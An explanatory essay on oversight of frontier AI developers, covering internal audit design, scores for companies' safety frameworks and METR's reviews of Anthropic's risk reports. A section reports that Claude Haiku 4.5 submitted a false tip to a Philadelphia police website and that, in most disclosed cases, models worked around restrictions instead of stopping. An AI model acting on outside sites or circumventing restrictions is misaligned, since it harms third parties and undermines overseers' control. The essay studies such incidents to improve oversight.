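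Figures on boards and AI have the same limitation. PwC found that 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, but this includes committees that promote AI as well as those that restrain it. It would be more useful to know how often a committee had changed or delayed a project.

### What internal auditors would do at a frontier developer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers the choices a developer would face. The paper was written for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, partly to help companies carry out the assurance role in the EU code.

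The first choice is what to audit. In the invented case of the developer whose filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons, auditors could work at three levels. At the model level, they would check whether the company's tests of the filter resemble real attacks. At the system level, they would check whether the logs record attempts to get past the filter, whether anyone receives the resulting alerts, and whether staff can contain an attack. At the governance level, they would check who approved the release, and whether that person had the authority to do so and received the safety staff's objections.

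Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date as attackers find new methods. System-level audits can use established computer security methods. Governance-level audits are the cheapest, since they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but a company can pass one while its technical controls fail. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known software weaknesses unrepaired, and hackers exploited them.

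The developer also has to decide whether its auditors should be employees or an outside firm. Employees would know the company and could examine sensitive material without taking it outside. But outsiders may feel that the company is auditing itself, and an engineer who moves into audit could end up judging controls they helped design. A waiting period before auditing one's former work reduces that conflict of interest. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it may want to sell the company other services, and the company would have to show it more confidential material.

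Gomez and colleagues favour a middle course, in which an internal head of audit reports to the board and hires outside specialists for particular jobs. The arrangement can change as the company grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later split the work between its own staff and outsiders, and was doing most of it in-house by 2024.

Access determines what the auditors can conclude. With policies and organisation charts, they can confirm that the company intends to test its filter. Procedures and technical designs show how the test should work. Only interviews and incident records reveal whether staff skip it near a deadline, and the auditors need logs or access to the model to check the results. Professional standards call for unrestricted access, but this could expose a frontier model to theft, and a stolen copy could do great harm. A developer can have auditors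 work in a secure room, or limit how much they see and for how long. OpenAI similarly gave the evaluator Apollo Research temporary, limited access to its models' internal reasoning. If the limits prevent a proper check, the auditors should say so and offer weaker assurance.

Most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. The computing power used to train AI models has been doubling about every six months, so by the next annual audit the newest models may have used four times as much as those the auditors last examined. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance and more frequent ones for the areas that change fastest. When something unexpected happens, auditors could carry out a short unscheduled review and report within six to eight weeks. Automated checks could run continuously, but they would need auditing too.

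Outside evaluators often test a model shortly before release, whereas internal auditors could follow a weakness for years and check that the company had fixed it. But internal auditors normally report to the board, and the public may never see their findings. An outside evaluator can publish its findings if its agreement with the company allows it. A developer that wants its directors and the public to trust its controls has reason to use both internal auditors and outside evaluators. The paper compares designs in theory and does not measure how well any of them works at an AI company.

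### What the developers' frameworks promise

Outsiders who can't inspect a company can still assess its published commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They drew the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. For each criterion, a framework scored from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

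Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for risk governance was 20%, with Anthropic highest at 49%, Meta at 15% and Google DeepMind at 12%. The table shows seven companies' governance scores.

| Company | Governance overall | Staff who challenge management | Risk reports to senior management and the board | Internal audit | Board-level risk committee |
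|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 35% | 50% | 75% | 0% | 90% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 50% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 18% | 10% or less | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |

The companies made stronger commitments to reporting than to challenging management. No company scored above 50% for challenging management, and seven scored 10% or less. OpenAI scored 50% because its Safety Advisory Group reviews management's plans, but its framework also lets leaders decide without the group. Anthropic sought comments from inside and outside the company but had no permanent body to challenge executives. If nobody has challenged the executives who report to it, a board may regularly receive plenty of information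 and still miss the main objection.

Governance also had the widest gap between typical and best practice. A company that copied the best provision from each of the 12 frameworks would score 75% on governance, nearly four times the median. Banks and airlines have used risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that the obstacle may be getting AI companies to adopt existing methods. The best provisions for analysing AI risks would together score only 39%, and good methods for this may not exist yet.

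The scores have some weaknesses. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third overall. The boundary between scores of 25% and 50% is a matter of judgement, although the researchers published their reasons for each of the 780 scores. The criteria also give credit for a promise to hire auditors, regardless of how good those auditors would be.

Most importantly, the scores are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct. A careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one with a detailed framework. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A framework may also omit something the company has. Anthropic scored 25% for a board risk committee because its policy didn't mention one, but its 2026 prospectus describes a safety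 and risk committee.

Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's scores, including its 49% for governance, describe the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers rescored them. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify a release by comparing the risks with those of competitors. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the new version refers only to a substantial acceleration.

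### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

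Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The operational team had the best chance to prevent the tip, because the people who set up a run decide which sites the model can reach. They can let it read a page but block it from submitting a form. A technical block is safer than an instruction, given how often the model worked around restrictions.

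An oversight function could have shortened the delay by running a daily automatic search of the logs for anything a model had sent to an outside site. That search might have found the tip the next morning. It would also have helped staff connect the cases. One spam message looks like an oddity, but several models or runs getting around restrictions suggest a common weakness, as NASA's records of seal damage did once someone combined them.

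The board might not have heard about a single false tip. Anthropic's policy requires prompt notice to directors of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. A spam message to a police force would probably not meet that standard or trigger California's reporting deadlines for critical safety incidents. A developer could close this gap by requiring that any unintended action affecting an outsider be reported to the oversight function within a day, and that the board receive a quarterly count of such actions.

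Suspending live access was a broad use of stop authority. It protects outsiders but makes tests less realistic, since a model may behave differently on a real website than on a copy. Anthropic therefore needs a condition for restoring access, such as showing that the model can't submit anything to a site outside an approved list.

Like the tip, another fault went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months, according to a cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A system-level audit would look for this kind of fault. The public learned of both problems because Anthropic disclosed them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company revealed voluntarily in the August report, provided that it had not left out the worst.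 Outsiders can check that only if they can see what the company knows.

### METR's check of the August report

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, was able to do this for one part of the report. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress, because that would leave people less time to notice and correct dangerous developments. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said in August that AI wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

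The private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

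Both descriptions fit 1.97, so the public version was not false on that figure. But a reader would probably have assumed the figure was well below two, and would not have known that the company thought it might have passed two. In this sense, the report understated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

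METR reached its own estimate after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

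On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising.

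METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. The remaining 20% could come from more staff or computing power, for example. A company may therefore pass a threshold of two if all acceleration counts, but not if only the part due to AI does. Companies should decide which to count before they get close to the threshold.

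Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without conceding METR's point about the July models. The timing doesn't establish that METR's review caused the announcement.

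METR's earlier reviews had also found problems. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of automated research. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The updated review accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, so outside criticism seems to have had some effect even though METR had no power to block anything.

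The terms of access limit what an outside reviewer can find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto their review or redact any of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But reviewers who see only a company's own argument can more easily find a weak step in it than a fact the company left out.

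For the November assessment, METR saw much more evidence but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

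Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, but they can't check whether the conclusion follows. This matters more than usual because METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have arrived at 1.3 or 3 from the same material.

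Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since describing how AI speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, and that could increase the risk METR was measuring. But Anthropic chose what to redact, and it has a commercial interest in secrecy. A second evaluator could read the unredacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms, reach an estimate before seeing METR's, and publish only the number and its uncertainty, which would reveal nothing about Anthropic's methods to its rivals. If the two estimates were far apart, readers would learn that the evidence was weaker than either conclusion suggested.
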